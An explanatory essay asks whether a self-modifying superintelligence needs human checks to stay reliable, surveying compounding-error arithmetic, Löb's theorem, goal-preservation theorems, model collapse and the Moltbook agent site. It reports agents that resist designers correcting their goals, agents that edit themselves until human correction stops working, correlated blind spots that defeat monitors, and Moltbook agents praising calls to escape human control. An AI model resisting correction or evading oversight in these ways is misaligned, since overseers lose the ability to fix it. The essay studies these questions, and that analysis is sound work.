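# Does a superintelligence need human checks to stay reliable?

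## The claim and what it would take for it to be true

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Writers who try to predict its behavior usually expect it to be capable of self-modification, which means changing its own code, weights (the numbers that training adjusts), memory or goals, or building its own successor. Some of these writers claim that a system with this ability will drift into error unless something outside it, particularly people, can catch its mistakes and have them corrected. Drift here means a gradual change away from accurate beliefs or intended goals that the system does not correct on its own.

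The claim usually starts from human fallibility. Foresight Institute's *mind children* says "We are all delusional", and includes leaders and the sages who thought they had found a cure. According to this argument, scientists, judges and voters get by because they catch one another's errors, and a machine will need something similar.

Self-modification is already partly real. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's model Claude had written more than 80% of the code that the company was merging by May 2026, though people still chose the goals. The end point of that trend is recursive self-improvement, where an AI system designs and develops its successor without human help. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, put the chance that a leading model can train its own successor by the end of 2028 at about 60%. (Clark also co-wrote the Anthropic piece, so these are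 not two separate witnesses.)

### Two kinds of reliability

Factual reliability means holding accurate beliefs, and value reliability means continuing to pursue the intended goals. Suppose a health ministry puts an AI in charge of reducing malaria deaths. Overestimating how well an insecticide works would be a factual failure. It would be a value failure if, over many revisions of itself, the AI came to aim at fewer *recorded* deaths and closed the clinics that record them, and this could happen even if its beliefs about mosquitoes were always accurate. Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* makes a similar distinction between a "defect in implementation", where the superintelligence miscalculates on the way to a goal, and a "defect in design", where it pursues the goals people gave it in a way that nobody intended.

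Data can expose a wrong prediction more readily than a wrong goal. If a system misjudges the insecticide's effect, the error shows up in next season's data, but a system whose goal is fewer recorded deaths rather than fewer deaths can get exactly the result it predicted. TurnTrout quotes a general thesis from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, that capabilities generalize further than alignment. Yudkowsky's example is evolution, which optimized hominids strictly for reproductive fitness and produced a species that flies to the Moon and no longer aims at fitness very closely. That is one historical case, and it may not carry over to trained machines. Still, a system's improving predictions don't show that it has the goals its builders intended.

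### A thousand changes

The basic argument for a check is that small risks compound. Suppose a system makes 1,000 changes to itself, and each has a 0.1% chance of causing a harmful error that the system doesn't notice. The chance that none of them causes such an error is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A check that catches 90% of these errors before they take effect would reduce the risk per change to 0.01% and raise the chance of avoiding them all to 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%.

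Clark does the same calculation for an alignment technique that is 99.9% accurate, and gets an accuracy of 95.12% after 50 generations of AI systems and 60.5% after 500.

The inputs in this example are invented, including the 90% catch rate, but a real rate is available for comparison. Anthropic looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai and found that an automated review by Claude would have caught about a third of them. At that rate, the chance of a clean run in the example is only about 51%. The sample contains only bugs that good engineers had already missed, which could make it unfair to the reviewer. But a check is meant to catch errors that the author missed, and the harmful errors in the example are also of that kind.

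The calculation depends on two assumptions of independence. The first concerns the overseer, the person or system that does the checking. A check that catches 90% of ordinary test mistakes will catch 90% of the system's own unnoticed mistakes only if the overseer doesn't share the misconceptions behind them. Suppose half of the harmful errors come from a misconception that the system and the overseer share. The check catches none of those and 90% of the others, so it catches 45% overall, and the chance of a clean run drops to about 58%. If the overseer is a copy with all the same misconceptions, the chance falls back to 37%. Adding more checks has the same problem. A second 90% check raises the chance of a clean run from 90% to 99% if its misses are independent of the first one's, but does nothing if both miss the same cases. Mistakes that two judges tend to make on the same cases are called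 correlated errors.

The calculation also assumes that every change carries the same independent risk, but a system might grow more careful as it grows more capable. If the risk starts at 0.1% and halves every hundred changes, the chance of a clean run levels off at about 82%. A system might also find and fix an old bug before it does much damage. But the risk would grow if an error in the part of the system that judges proposed changes let in further errors. Anthropic says that rare misalignment could compound as models build their successors, or that the models could turn out to be aligned and capable enough to find solutions people have missed.

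The arithmetic is the same whether the 90% belongs to a human checker, a rival model or a suite of automatic tests. In Anthropic's code review, a machine did the checking and humans had written the missed bugs.

### Necessary, sufficient and useful

A condition is necessary for an outcome if the outcome cannot happen without it, sufficient if it guarantees the outcome, and useful if it makes the outcome more likely. Going from 37% to 90% shows only that a check is useful, not that it is necessary or sufficient.

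Suppose a system counts as reliable if it has at least a 99% chance of a clean run. The 90% check is not sufficient, because it still leaves a 10% chance of failure. It is also not necessary, because a system that cut its own risk per change from 0.1% to 0.001% would reach 99% with no check. Calling the check necessary means claiming that no system could ever do this on its own. The compounding argument cannot establish that, because it takes the error rate as given.

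Besides missing errors, a check may test for the wrong thing. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) contains a theorem that when the evaluation criterion does not match the intended objective, a better search for improvements can raise the score faster without producing the behavior that people wanted. Even if an overseer is right about every error, the corrections may have no effect. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, describe a learner with two channels, one for task reward and one for human correction. The learner edits its own update rule until correction has almost no influence. It still looks competent, and its update procedure still runs, but the same amount of feedback changes it less and less.

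Strict necessity is a claim about all possible systems, so a single reliable unchecked system would refute it, even one that exists only in theory. Two mathematical approaches are candidates for such a counterexample. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013) starts from the idea that each self-change should add no significant independent risk of catastrophe. Proof looks promising here because, if the axioms are true, a system that proves each change safe takes on no significant new risk at each step. The work only partly solved the logical difficulties, and it left open how to extend the method to agents that reason with probabilities. The Multiverse According to Ben (2020) uses a different mathematical approach to reach the tentative conclusion that an extremely powerful mind that has gone through many goal-driven self-modifications may keep its goals approximately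 the same "in spirit". Neither is a finished counterexample, but anyone who asserts strict necessity has to show that every such attempt must fail.

The negative results don't yet show that a superintelligence needs human checks to stay reliable. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) finds that values can drift even when the agent's error is bounded at every step. Its model gives human operators no way to correct the agent, so it cannot show that they would stop the drift. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that, in the fully general case, no check that is guaranteed to finish can both reject every non-improvement and accept every real improvement. Moving the check outside the system does not by itself remove this limit. The paper lists occasional external or human grounding among the measures that make guarantees attainable, along with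 timeouts, limits on the number of candidates and restricted programming languages.

A weaker, practical version of the claim, that nobody currently knows how to do without human checks, is much easier to defend. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that developers mix outside signal into self-improvement loops ad hoc, and that nobody has worked out the minimum rate that keeps improvement going. The practical version could be true today even if the strict version is false, and it would stop being true once someone found a way to do without the checks.

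### Four versions of the claim

People who say that a superintelligence "needs correction" can mean quite different things. The table runs from the weakest version to the strongest.

| Version | What the system needs | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Some correction | A process that finds and fixes its errors, which may be its own | A system that stays reliable without correcting anything |
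| The world | Feedback from outside, such as the results of experiments | A system that stays reliable by internal reasoning alone |
| Other minds | The judgment of other agents, human or artificial | A system that stays reliable with experiments and no other judge |
| People | Human judgment | A system that stays reliable with only AI overseers |

Each version implies the ones above it, since people are minds and other minds are part of the world outside the system. If a superintelligence needs people, then all four versions are true. But a version can be true even if the ones below it are false, and many loose arguments go wrong by showing that a system needs feedback and concluding that it needs us.

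Hardly anyone would dispute that a system needs some correction. Even an agent that makes only the changes it can prove safe is correcting itself when it rejects the others. But this need for correction isn't an argument for human oversight, because the system might do all the correcting itself.

There is experimental evidence for the version about the world. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) tested learners on recovering a hidden mechanism. In a closed loop, where the learner trained only on its own output, it stayed perfectly consistent with the evidence it had accepted but barely improved on outside tests. With independent verification of randomly chosen cases, accuracy reached 0.990, 0.452 higher than in the closed loop. Self-consistency was therefore a poor guide to the truth in this set-up. However, the experiment concerns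 factual reliability and gives no reason to think the verifier has to be a mind.

Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* describes an arrangement in which some AI systems would critique, supervise and even rewrite others. With the right checks and balances, this might protect human interests even if no single system were safe. The obvious worry is correlated errors, since two copies of one model provide little more oversight than one if they have the same blind spots.

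Some sources explicitly argue that a superintelligence needs people. In Harvard Gazette's *rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025), the economist Glen Weyl argues that digital systems become dangerous when we separate them from people, because "they don't have the feedback to maintain homeostasis" (keep themselves in balance). *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (2025) holds that a safe superintelligence requires real-time human oversight, together with principled constraints and internal mechanisms. It also warns that current supervision may become inadequate as AI advances, and calls for highly automated evaluation to help. The requirement and the warning are in tension, because a person's unaided judgment becomes less useful as a check as the gap in ability widens. Human oversight would then depend on whether scalable oversight (methods meant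 to let a weaker overseer judge a stronger system correctly) can make up the difference.

Weyl's remark gives a reason to want feedback, but it doesn't show that only people can supply it. That further claim is most plausible for value reliability. If the intended goals are human goals, people have a special standing to say whether a system still serves them, which they don't have on a factual question like the mass of the Moon. Even so, a system might need people as a source of evidence about what they want without needing them to judge every change.

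### Two different claims

Some people believe that humans have a right to stay in charge, whether or not machines make mistakes. Similarly, voters may dismiss a government without having to prove it incompetent. Transpolitica discusses whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy, which it calls the gorilla problem, and treats this question as broader than any particular kind of defect. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) considers the possibility that a superintelligence might accept correction, even with the power to refuse it, because it saw human trust and institutional legitimacy as useful for governing well. That reason could hold even if the machine made no errors.

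Another common claim is that we must restrain an AI that already has bad goals by limiting what it can do. The claim about reliability also covers a system that starts out with good goals and accurate beliefs and then loses them. Wang and colleagues argue that a system can stop responding to correction without any hostile intent, because its changes to itself have removed its capacity to learn from the correction. Confining such a system would limit the damage but wouldn't stop it from drifting further.

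A system can be prone to error and still be powerful. A commenter on the post *superintelligent ai will make mistakes* points out that Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was wrong, and asks whether such mistakes do much to reduce the human advantage over chimpanzees. They don't, and a superintelligence that badly needed correction might still be able to prevent it.

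## Mathematical results on agents that modify themselves

The main theoretical argument against drift is that an agent with a goal has a reason to keep it. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect their goals unless something counteracts the tendency. A change to an agent's own software affects everything it does afterward, so a change that subtly altered its goal could do harm forever, by the agent's present standards. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of a book-loving agent that acquires the goal of burning books. An agent that can foresee such a change will take great care to avoid it.

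In the talk, Omohundro allows three exceptions. An agent might have a goal that refers to its own stored goal, or it might delete part of a goal that takes up too much memory, but he thinks both cases unlikely. Third, an agent in a conflict may gain by giving itself a real desire for revenge, even revenge that would harm the agent too, and letting its opponent see it, because then the opponent will believe its threats. The agent would have good reasons for this change, but its builders would have a more vengeful machine than the one they made.

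### Judging the future by present goals

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) turned the argument into a theorem in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. In their model, at each step an agent acts on the world and chooses the policy it will follow at the next step. A policy is a rule that picks an action given everything that has happened so far. Each step brings a utility between 0 and 1, and the agent multiplies the value of utility by a discount factor γ, which is less than 1, for each step of delay. A utility of 1 at every step is therefore worth 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), or 100 if γ is 0.99.

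Whether an agent keeps its goal depends on how it evaluates the future. An AI that plays chess through a text interface might find a bug that lets it replace its utility function (the formula that scores outcomes) with one that always returns 1. A hedonistic agent, in Everitt and colleagues' terms, scores each future moment with the function it will have then, so it uses the bug and loses interest in chess. An ignorant agent scores the future with its present function, but predicts the future as if it will always follow its present policy (its rule for choosing actions). It therefore sees no difference between one self-modification and another, and may wreck itself by accident. A realistic agent also uses its present function, but predicts that its modified version would choose the later moves. It doesn't use the bug, because a version that scores every outcome the same would win fewer games.

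According to the theorem, if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by its original goals. If a possible successor policy would do worse in some situation that might come up, choosing it has a lower expected value than keeping the current policy, so an optimal agent doesn't choose it. In the proof, the same reasoning applies at every later step. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proved a similar result for agents that modify themselves only when they gain by it. The 2016 theorem also covers agents that will make a change that leaves them no better off.

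This theorem comes close to a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligence strictly needs human checks to stay reliable, since it describes a self-modifying agent that keeps its goals forever with nobody checking it. But the agent has to choose the best action every time and know how each modification will affect its later choices. The theorem also doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the chess program to make it report wins that never happened, since that would change the agent's evidence but not its goal.

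A realistic agent protects whatever goal it starts with, including a bad one. Everitt and colleagues note that the agent will resist if its designers try to fix a mistake in its utility function. If the designers built it to learn its goals gradually, it may rewrite itself to stop learning. An agent whose goal never drifts could therefore need human correction more than one whose goal does, and be less willing to accept it.

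### Agents that choose slightly badly

In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Jakub Tětek, Marek Sklenka and Tomáš Gavenčiak used the same model but made the agent slightly imperfect. They worked out how much value the agent could lose through each of four kinds of imperfection. The loss at step t is the value still available from that step onward minus the value the agent will actually get after all its rewrites.

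| Agent | What is imperfect | Worst-case loss at step t | Does it grow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-optimizer | Its choices: its plan is worth up to ε less than the best plan | min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ)) | Yes, exponentially, up to the maximum |
| ε-misaligned | Its utility function, by up to ε in any situation | 2ε/(1 − γ) | No |
| ε-ignorant | Its predictions, by up to ε in probability at each step | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | No |
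| Impatient | Its discount factor, which is too low | Depends on the right and wrong discount factors | No |

The formula for the ε-optimizer is easy to derive. Because of discounting, a loss of δ at step t counts for only γᵗ⁻¹δ at step 1. The agent's original plan is within ε of the best one, so γᵗ⁻¹δ is at most ε, and δ is at most ε/γᵗ⁻¹. No agent can lose more than the total available, 1/(1 − γ).

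When ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the total is 100, and the agent can lose at most 0.01 at first. This limit doubles about every 69 steps, reaching 1.5 after 500 steps, 31 after 800, and the full 100 after about 917. With the same ε and γ = 0.9, the total is 10, and the limit reaches it after about 67 steps.

This gradual decay can look sudden from outside. To show that an agent can perform this badly, Tětek and colleagues construct one that chooses between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0. At γ = 0.99, it takes the good action for 917 steps, and then its latest version takes the worthless action forever. At step 1, utility 917 steps away counts for about a ten-thousandth as much as immediate utility, so the whole collapse lowers the value of the original plan by just under 0.01. An overseer who judged the agent by its results would have seen 917 perfect scores before the failure. To catch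 it in time, the overseer would have had to examine what the next version was going to do.

The growth comes entirely from discounting. Over a fixed number of steps without discounting, the same derivation gives a limit of ε at every step. If people do care that much less about the distant future, the agent has done little wrong. The growth is a problem if they care about the long term and made the agent discount it only because planning far ahead takes too much computation.

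The theorem also requires the agent to be within ε of the best only at the start. If the agent still meets that standard at a later point, measured from then on, the loss is at most ε. Testing each new version against the original standard would therefore stop the loss from growing. This is a good argument for repeated checks, but the mathematics does not require a person to do them. The agent could try to do them itself, although Tětek and colleagues point out that its reasoning about its own imperfection would be subject to the same error.

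Errors from a slightly wrong goal don't compound like this, because the agent judges every change by that same goal and chooses perfectly by it, so it never adopts a successor that does worse by it. With ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 2% of the total, however many times the agent rewrites itself. But this bound requires the utility function to be within ε of the correct one in *every* possible situation. In the malaria example, reducing recorded deaths is nearly the same goal as reducing deaths while the clinics are open, but once they close, the two goals differ too much to meet this requirement.

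False beliefs don't compound through self-modification either, but they can cause large losses from the start. At ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the limit on the loss is 99.5 out of 100. In one of the paper's examples, an agent gets 1 per step until the first bad signal and nothing after that. One action never causes a bad signal and the other causes one 2% of the time, but the agent believes that both carry a 1% risk, so it has no reason to avoid the dangerous one. If it takes that action, it loses about two-thirds of the attainable value. An agent with the same beliefs that couldn't modify itself would lose just as much.

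All of these figures are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that a typical agent would do so badly. They put a hard cap on the size of the errors, while a more realistic model might allow rare large errors. They also let the agent modify itself in any way at any time, although they suspect that even a limited ability to self-modify could add up to an almost unlimited one over a long period. Their model doesn't include people correcting the agent.

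### Why an agent cannot vouch for its equal

An obvious remedy for careless choices is to require proof. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design, can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 work on tiling agents identified an obstacle to this kind of plan. *Seeking Collaborators* explains that a set of properties "tiles" if an agent and a successor that both have them will never make a self-modification that changes them. Researchers had hoped that acting only on proof would tile.

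The agent can't check all its successor's actions in advance, because the point of building a smarter successor is that it will think of things the agent can't. *New report* (2015), from MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, introduces a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on how an agent could reason reliably about its future versions. The agent needs a general guarantee that whatever the successor proves to be safe really is safe. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) stresses that this guarantee has to cover any judgment the successor might ever make.

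Suppose the agent and its successor reason in the same formal system, T. To get the guarantee, the agent must prove in T, for every statement P, that if T proves P then P is true. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, rules this out. It states that T can prove "if T proves P, then P" only when T can prove P. Let P be "0 = 1". If T could prove "if T proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", then T could prove 0 = 1, and from that it could prove anything, including that every rewrite is safe. So if T is consistent, the agent can't get this guarantee for a successor that reasons in T, or even for itself. Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem* describes this as the impossibility of formally believing that "anything that I believe is true."

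An agent could approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system, since a strong system can often prove a weaker one sound. But the successor would then have to build something weaker still, so the agents would lose reasoning power with each generation instead of improving themselves.

Researchers have proposed several ways around the obstacle. One is to change the rules of belief. Löb's theorem depends on some natural assumptions, such as that an agent which believes something also believes that it believes it. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when an agent can reflect on itself in this way, and offers two weaker logics that avoid the problem. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* instead adds a symbol for statements that the agent is entitled to assert,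 and lets the agent activate a successor if it can prove that it is entitled to assert that the successor will succeed. This is a weaker requirement than proving that the successor will succeed.

Another approach is to stop trying to approve everything in advance. *Working through a small tiling result* traces the failure to a proof of fixed length that has to justify trusting future proofs of any length, and suggests that an agent can do better by considering each successor when it comes up. Amin proposes in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that every modification should come with its own proof, so that programmers can prove things about a system even while it rewrites itself. These proposals need only a proof checker, which can be a very simple program, but they limit the system to changes for which somebody can find a proof.

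Some researchers have moved from proof-based approaches to probabilistic ones. One of them, replying in the comments on *Seeking Collaborators*, said they had lost interest in the approach based on Löb's theorem because probabilistic results seemed strong enough. A tiling theorem by Demski, Hsia and Rapoport uses the probabilistic approach, but it assumes that the agent knows exactly what its future self will choose. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned research note, relaxes this assumption and shows that an error of ε about future choices adds at most ε to the appeal of a self-modification. This is much milder than the exponential growth for ε-optimizers. However, the error must still shrink to zero as the agent learns, for every modification it might consider, and the note doesn't show that any agent can achieve this.

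Most working self-improving programs have no such guarantees. Coding agents that edit their own code usually keep the versions that score well on programming benchmarks, on the assumption that a better programmer will also make better edits to itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that an agent's benchmark score is a poor guide to its potential for further self-improvement.

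A human overseer would be no better able to guarantee that everything a successor will ever prove is true. Proving this requires assumptions stronger than the successor's. Mathematicians use such assumptions when they prove ordinary arithmetic sound within set theory. But if a superintelligence reasons in a system as strong as any that people accept, people can't prove that system sound. They can only assume it is, and the machine could make the same assumption. People can still check proofs one at a time, but so can a program. They can also trust a method because it has worked well so far, but the machine can use that evidence too.

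People therefore have no special role in Löb's theorem. It shows that nobody with the same assumptions can prove that an equally strong successor won't make mistakes, not that the successor will make them. The open problem is when trust without proof makes sense. The page *Abram Demski*, from the research training program MATS, describes an attempt to model human progress and AI progress as two separate reasoners and ask when one should trust the other.

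### Correcting errors from the inside

Engineers build very reliable machines from unreliable parts without solving any of these problems. *Increasingly bizarre typos?*, an essay mostly about error correction, argues that a fairly small amount of it is almost as good as an infinite amount. The argument relies on a theorem by John von Neumann, which shows that if the parts of a computer fail less often than a certain threshold, moderate redundancy can make errors as rare as anyone likes. Quantum computers have a similar threshold. The essay concludes that a self-designed AI could make practically no errors whenever it chose to.

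Suppose that 19 judges vote on every proposed change, each judge is wrong 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is then wrong only about four times in a million, and the chance of getting through 1,000 changes without a wrong verdict is 99.6%. With 31 judges, the chance of getting through a million changes without a wrong verdict is 99.3%. All 31 could be parts of the same system, so on these assumptions an agent could reach the 99% standard for a clean run with no outside check.

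But judges that share a design are likely to have correlated errors. If a shared blind spot affects one change in 10,000, the chance of making 1,000 changes without hitting it is about 90%, however many judges vote. Voting also can't restore information that every copy has lost, which is a danger for systems that learn only from their own output.

It is also hard to say what counts as an error. A bit in a memory chip is wrong if it differs from the one somebody stored there, but a self-improving mind is supposed to change. The essay admits that the idea of an error is fuzzy for humanlike thought, but replies that recognizing a mistake is often easier than having the thought. It gives P ≠ NP as the reason, which nobody has proved. The claim seems right for proofs and computer programs, but is less clear for goals. An agent could keep many copies of its original utility function and restore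 any that became corrupted, but this would preserve the original goal even if it was mistaken.

There is also an informal argument that no amount of error correction can contain every long-run failure of a system that keeps changing. Any method of control depends on a model of what might go wrong. That model has to be simpler than the world, and failures happen where it leaves something out. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX in flight because workers had not put its bolts back. The company and its regulator both had procedures to prevent such errors, and the aircraft was already under close scrutiny after two fatal crashes. More layers of inspection help only with problems that at least one layer is designed to detect. Engineers can hope that an ordinary machine's unknown problems will become fewer with experience, but a self-modifying system keeps creating new ones as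 it learns and rebuilds itself.

This argument is a good reason to doubt any promise of permanent, perfect safety. But it isn't a theorem, and it doesn't show how often serious failures would happen. The system might also get better at finding problems faster than it creates them. The argument also applies to human overseers, whose models of a superintelligence would be simpler than its model of itself. People would help to the extent that they noticed things the machine missed.

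### Declining to improve

Perhaps a capable AI would avoid the danger by not modifying itself. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024) argues this by applying the usual reasons for people to fear a smarter machine to an AI that is considering building one. (Salib notes that words like "fear" can be metaphors here.) Whether its maker is a human or an AI, a highly capable system can have almost any goal, most goals give it a reason to acquire resources and protect itself, and the system is hard to align with its maker's goals.

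Suppose an AI whose goal is to make paper clips builds a smarter AI with a copy of its goal. If the goal credits each machine only with the clips it makes itself, the new machine is a stronger competitor for steel. The first AI could try to avoid this by having both pursue a shared score, or by modifying its own code instead of building a separate machine. But Salib argues that it would still face much the same problems that people face in aligning AI, including harmful subgoals that a system picks up while learning to achieve its main goal.

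The outcome then depends on the order in which AI systems acquire three abilities: improving themselves, recognizing the risk and aligning the improved version. Salib thinks they will probably recognize the risk before they can remove it, because humans have already seen the danger but have not solved alignment. He also thinks AIs could cooperate better than people do to avoid an arms race. He predicts that progress will level off for a time around human level, at least if the decision is up to the AIs.

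Omohundro also starts from the premise that an agent judges its successor by its own present goals, but he reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He thinks it is hopeless to try to stop these systems from improving themselves, because greater ability serves almost any goal and a clever system will find its way around barriers. The disagreement is mostly about whether the agent can trust the improved version. The theorem about realistic agents assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do. Salib's agent doesn't know, and Löb's theorem is one reason it might not find out by proof.

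Salib's argument is plausible for an agent that is cautious and free to choose, but AI systems may not get to choose. If developers trained the next model anyway, the current model's reluctance would make little difference. Even a free agent would have to be cautious every time. The ε-optimizer that behaves perfectly for 917 steps could turn down dangerous upgrades for that long and then accept one.

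The argument also leaves the question about superintelligence largely open. An AI that stops improving at human level isn't a superintelligence, and it would have a reason to start improving again once it believed it could align its successors. In the meantime, it would keep learning from new data and adding to its memory, and the informal argument about unknown failures applies to those changes as well as to deliberate upgrades.

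## Experiments on AI systems that learn from their own output

In a closed loop, a system learns only from its own output or that of its copies. In each round, it generates a batch of material, such as conversations or solved problems, and selects the parts it rates as good. It then trains on those parts, which makes it more likely to produce similar material, and the updated system generates the next batch.

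Such a loop can lose important behavior by chance alone. Suppose a medical chatbot should tell the user to call an ambulance in one conversation out of 10,000, and at first it does. If it generates 10,000 conversations for the next round of training, the chance that none contains this advice is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A batch without the advice doesn't directly train the chatbot to keep giving it. The simplest learner, which just copies the frequencies in its latest batch, would then lose the advice forever, because it can't generate examples of something it never does. For that learner, the chance of losing the advice within 20 rounds is about 91%. It would still handle colds and headaches well, so its average score would barely change.

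Larger batches reduce this risk. With 100,000 conversations, the chance of missing the advice in any one round is only about 1 in 22,000, but behavior ten times rarer is as likely to be missed as the advice was before. Real neural networks are also less fragile than this simple learner, because training on related conversations, such as ones about chest pain, can help preserve the advice.

### Model collapse

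In 2023 and 2024, several research groups reported that when they trained each generation of a model on the previous generation's output, the models got worse until they were useless. This became known as model collapse, and it led to fears that AI-written text would ruin the web as a source of training data.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, pointed out that most of these experiments threw away the old data at every generation. They trained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories. When each new model learned only from the previous model's stories, the error rate rose with every generation. By the eighth, one model was producing phrases like "Grandma's possibilitant". When the researchers kept the original stories and added each generation's output to them, the error rate stayed level or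 fell. The larger amount of data doesn't explain this, because models trained on equally large collections of purely synthetic stories still got worse, though more slowly.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved a version of this result for a simple linear model. If each generation's data replace the last, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. If the data accumulate, generation *i* adds at most 1/*i*² as much error as the first, so the total stays below 1.65 times the first generation's error. If the dataset grows at the same rate but contains only synthetic data, generation *i* adds 1/*i* as much, so the total still grows without limit, but slowly.

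Keeping the original data did not prevent all the damage. Models that generated images of faces still got slowly worse and stopped producing details such as glasses, which fits the idea that rare features disappear first. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes collapse mainly to a gradual loss of information about the real data, and describes two remedies from earlier research: keeping the old data and regularly adding new real data. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a finding that accumulating too much synthetic data can make a model worse than one trained on the real data alone.

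GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, not people, wrote the children's stories used as "real" data in the language experiment. These stories prevented collapse because they came from outside the loop and stayed the same.

### The self-evolution trilemma

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, extend this kind of reasoning from data quality to safety. They claim that a society of AI agents cannot have all three of the following properties:

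- continuous self-evolution, so that it keeps learning and improving
- complete isolation, so that it depends on no human annotation or other outside intervention
- safety invariance, so that it stays aligned with human values throughout

They count factual accuracy as part of safety, so their claim covers both factual and value reliability.

To measure safety, they imagine an ideal probability distribution, π\*, over everything the system might write. If Pₜ is the system's actual distribution at round *t*, its distance from the ideal is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

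D(π\*‖Pₜ) = Σ π\*(z) log [π\*(z)/Pₜ(z)],

where the sum is over all possible outputs z. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. Suppose we sort outputs only into safe and unsafe, and the ideal system's outputs are safe 99% of the time. A system whose outputs are safe 90% of the time then has a divergence of 0.07, and one at 50% has a divergence of 0.64. In its full form, the measure also penalizes a loss of variety. A machine that answered every question with the same polite sentence would be very far from the ideal, even though it was harmless.

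The argument begins with a standard theorem, the data processing inequality. In an isolated system, each new state depends only on the previous state, so anything the new state contains about human values must have come through the old one. It's like making a photocopy of a photocopy. If I(π\*; Θₜ) is the amount of information that the system's state at round *t* carries about the ideal, then

I(π\*; Θₜ₊₁) ≤ I(π\*; Θₜ).

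This means the information can't increase, but it could stay the same forever, for example if the system stores an exact copy of its first version. A system can also have the information without acting on it, just as a burglar may know the law and still break it. And a system can improve a great deal without new information, as a chess program does when it starts with only the rules and plays against itself.

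The inequality implies that an isolated system can't learn anything about human values that wasn't already implicit in its starting state. If the builders left something out, or people later change their minds, the system has no way to find out. This is a good reason for a superintelligence to keep learning from people what they want.

To show that safety decays, Wang and colleagues must also assume that training on a batch with nothing similar to some safe behavior reduces the probability of that behavior by at least a fixed fraction on average, apart from a small error term. If the fraction is 10% and we ignore the error term, 20 such batches in a row would reduce the probability to about 12% of its original value. The theorem applies once the behavior has become so rare that batches often contain nothing similar to it.

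The assumption is plausible for a system that forgets what it doesn't practice, but a system could avoid the problem by practicing rare behavior on purpose. The formal conclusion is also weaker than the impossibility Wang and colleagues claim, because it covers only what "typically" happens once learning has concentrated on too narrow a range of outputs. They support the stronger claim with an analogy to the second law of thermodynamics, by which a closed system becomes more disordered. But a computer without human data isn't a closed system, because it still draws electricity and can use some of that energy to correct errors.

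They also ran two experiments for 20 rounds each, with agents built on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. In one, a questioner and a solver improved each other through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs. In the other, agents discussed topics and saved summaries to memory. In the reinforcement learning experiment, the average harmfulness of the agents' responses to harmful requests rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 5, and their truthfulness fell. In the memory experiment, harmfulness rose more slowly but truthfulness fell faster.

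The agents already scored badly on the harmfulness test, at 3.6, before the first round. More importantly, Wang and colleagues didn't run the same systems with outside data for comparison, so they can't show that isolation, rather than further training of any kind, caused the decline.

In *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 14 billion parameters on posts written by AI agents, and separately on the same number of posts from Reddit, where most of the writers are presumably people. The model's score on a truthfulness test fell from 0.366 to 0.187 with the AI agents' posts and to 0.214 with the Reddit posts. Without the Reddit comparison, the first drop would have looked like evidence that AI-written text is harmful to learn from. In the version with the least training, the Reddit model did slightly worse than the other one, at 0.209 against 0.231.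 Human data gave little protection in this case, though they tested only one base model on one truthfulness test.

### Moltbook was not sealed off from people

The posts by AI agents came from Moltbook, a site similar to Reddit that opened in January 2026 for agents only. Wang and colleagues treat it as an example of a closed society and attribute several episodes to isolation. Agents joined a new religion called Crustafarianism and wrote doctrines for it. They praised a post in which an account called WinWard urged AIs to break free of human control, and some helped develop a discussion about destroying civilization. One agent proposed replacing English with a language built from 256 logical symbols.

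But people were heavily involved in Moltbook. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) cites an investigation by the security company Wiz, which found that about 17,000 human accounts operated the site's 1.5 million agents. Journalists found that a security flaw let people post as any agent.

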